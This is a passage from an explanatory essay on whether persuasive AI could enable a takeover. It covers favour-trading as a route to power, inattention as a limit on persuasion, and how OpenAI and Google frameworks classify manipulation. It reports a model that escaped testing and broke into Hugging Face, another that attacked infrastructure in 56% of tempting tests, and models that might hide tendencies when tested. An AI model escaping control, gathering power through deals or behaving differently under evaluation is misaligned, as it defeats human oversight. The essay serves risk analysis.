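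Linch thinks present systems are not at that level, placing the AIs of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in short experimental conversations, but only between the median person and the median professional in the wider world. The lower estimate covers skills that experiments seldom test, including maintaining long relationships and building a movement. It also reflects how much businesses use AI. Industries that depend on persuasion use it about as much as other office work does, whereas software engineers, whose work AI does well, use it far more. This evidence is indirect, since a company might avoid AI salespeople because customers dislike them, even if the AI sold more.

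How much persuasion matters to a takeover depends partly on how broadly one defines persuasion. Linch's definition excludes only unskilled threats and unskilled payments, so almost any plan that involves people will need some persuasion. That makes the claim about takeovers more plausible but less specific.

Linch also fears harm that falls short of a takeover. Persuasive AIs could spread false beliefs just when people need to make good decisions about AI, or lock in preferences that people would have rejected after more thought. Unlike a favour, these harms would require lasting changes in what many people believe or want. The evidence that most persuasion fades within months is therefore more reassuring about these harms than about favours. However, that evidence comes mostly from single conversations, and these harms could come from systems that people talk to every day.

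Linch wrote most of the article before several reports in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research. In a note added later, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do all of that research by itself, and leans towards making a pause in AI development the higher priority. The order matters because a system that could already build better versions of itself might have less need to persuade people.

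### Deals that change nobody's values

An AI might also gain power without manipulating anyone. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. A persuader who can only offer their own favours will soon run out of them, but one who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the benefit, as a dealer in a financial market profits by connecting buyers and sellers.

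Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s, as told by the biographer Robert Caro. The Democratic leader had almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had both lost their seats. Johnson noticed that senators often sat on committees that didn't interest them much, because seats went largely by seniority. He treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. He also learned who needed campaign money and who only needed to appear to vote a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew future favours depended on him.

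A capable AI could keep track of far more people than Johnson did and find trades that no human would notice. As it became known for solving problems, more people would tell it what they wanted, which would help it find still more trades. Binder regards this as a minimum for how persuasive such an AI could be, since it could also manipulate people.

People might help a misaligned AI even if they didn't want it to become powerful. Suppose an AI offers a million people a deal worth $1,000 each, and every acceptance gives the AI a little more power, which harms each of the million by a fifth of a cent. Someone who refuses loses $1,000 and spares themselves a fifth of a cent of harm. But if everyone accepts, each person gains $1,000 and suffers $2,000 of harm. Kahan's argument about partisans has the same structure, because in both cases a choice that is sensible for each person is bad for everyone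 when they all make it.

People who understood the problem could still act together, for example by passing a law that limits what one AI system may control. Countries already restrict mergers between companies, even when every shareholder would gain. Binder considers whether competition might also help, since rival AIs could offer people better terms and an AI loyal to its user could compare the offers. But a system with a small advantage would find better trades and use the proceeds to increase its lead, so competition might not last.

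Persuasion experiments can't easily test this argument, because it doesn't rely on changing anyone's opinion. Exchanging favours is closer to payment than to persuasion as researchers usually study it. Everyday evidence partly supports Binder, since people often accept useful deals from companies they dislike. Johnson's example is weaker evidence, because he held an office that let him deliver what he promised, and he is a single case that Binder chose to illustrate the idea. An AI would first need people to put it in a position to arrange such trades, and they might remove it from that position if they saw what it was doing.

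### People who don't listen, and systems that don't ask

An AI can't persuade anyone who ignores it. Tadepalli thinks this explains why AI persuaded people so well in experiments but apparently had so little effect in the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli also says that plenty of automated accounts online have no visible influence. One watchdog found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. This doubt is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the low response to campaign chatbots.

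Inattention greatly reduces an AI's chance of getting someone to comply with a request. If only 1.7% of people reply, as in the texting campaign that Tadepalli cites, and 2% of those comply, the AI will succeed with only 0.034% of the people it contacts. Its chance of at least one success among 100 people would be about 3%, compared with 87% if everyone replied, and it would have to contact nearly 6,000 people to reach 87%.

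Contacting so many people would also make the AI easier to catch. Suppose 5% of those who reply report the request, as before, and 1% of those who ignore it also report it. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports the request is then only about 3%. People can report a request without being persuaded of anything, as they do when they forward a suspicious email to their IT department.

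This argument is strong when applied to strangers but much weaker when applied to AI assistants. Hundreds of millions of people choose to start conversations with an AI, and many ask it what they should do. People who would turn away a canvasser may already be consulting an assistant, though they might still ignore it if it raised a subject they hadn't asked about. Tadepalli limits the argument to direct persuasion about politics and on social media, and accepts that an AI controlling a platform could influence people by changing what it recommended to them.

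A sufficiently capable system might hardly need to persuade anyone, because it could break into a computer instead of persuading someone to give it access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a different, unreleased OpenAI model escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

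A model that can attack other systems may not be inclined to. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried. That is encouraging, although a model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

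Systems like these still depend on people to provide tools and access, and the companies that own the computers can switch them off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. A misaligned system that needed no active help would therefore still benefit if a few executives decided not to pause it. They might decide this for commercial reasons, without any persuasion from the system.

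### How developers define the danger

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. Its first Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three, so persuasion alone gave the model its overall rating of medium.

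OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The new version covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and that it would handle them through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

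Critics objected to the removal at the time. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

OpenAI's reasoning is easier to defend for mass persuasion than for small favours. Changes in political opinion usually take time to do damage, and opponents can reply. A single favour that helped a misaligned system escape its developer's control could do harm at once and might be impossible to reverse. The framework partly allows for this. OpenAI said it would further study the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving away access or information. The framework therefore still covers persuasion as a step towards other harms, but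 not as a danger that OpenAI would measure separately before each release.

OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 version of the framework. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, and Constantin attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face breach and Astra's skill at cyberattacks, neither of which has much to do with persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it judged that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

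In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

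Google recommends the same protection against theft for a model that reached this threshold as for one that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It recommends nothing stricter because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The evidence on political opinions supports this, since even a short warning can weaken the effect of an AI's arguments, and campaigns can answer them. It is less clear what society could do about a single harmful favour that nobody else knew about.

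Google also classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to cause harm. Its first threshold for misalignment is whether a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model that manipulated people for its own ends could therefore be dangerous without clearly meeting either definition, although Google's assessments of misalignment may consider the model's other capabilities. The wording about beliefs and behaviour also fits a persuasion campaign better than a request for a single favour. An AI that got one clerk in a hundred to make a bad payment would not be changing behaviour systematically, and the clerk's beliefs might stay the same.

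Google has published the experiments behind its assessments, which Akbulut and colleagues ran on policies, investments and health supplements. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes a model's efficacy (whether it changes minds) from its propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). The models used such tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. For misalignment, it matters more how often a model uses them when nobody has asked it to, and a model that recognised the test might hide that tendency.

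Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. Google therefore can't assume that a model's results on investments apply to politics. It also can't assume that the studies' results apply when an AI asks people for help, because none of the studies tested whether anyone would break a rule at work.

Google plans to extend the tests to audio, video and AI systems that can take actions. It is also looking for an ethical way to test manipulation in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where King suggests that people might be more susceptible. Most of the evidence on strong attitudes suggests that people are less susceptible when an AI argues against their beliefs. But they might be easier to manipulate if the AI agreed with their beliefs and used them to justify a request, as Trump's supporters became more willing to back a policy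 after hearing that he favoured it.
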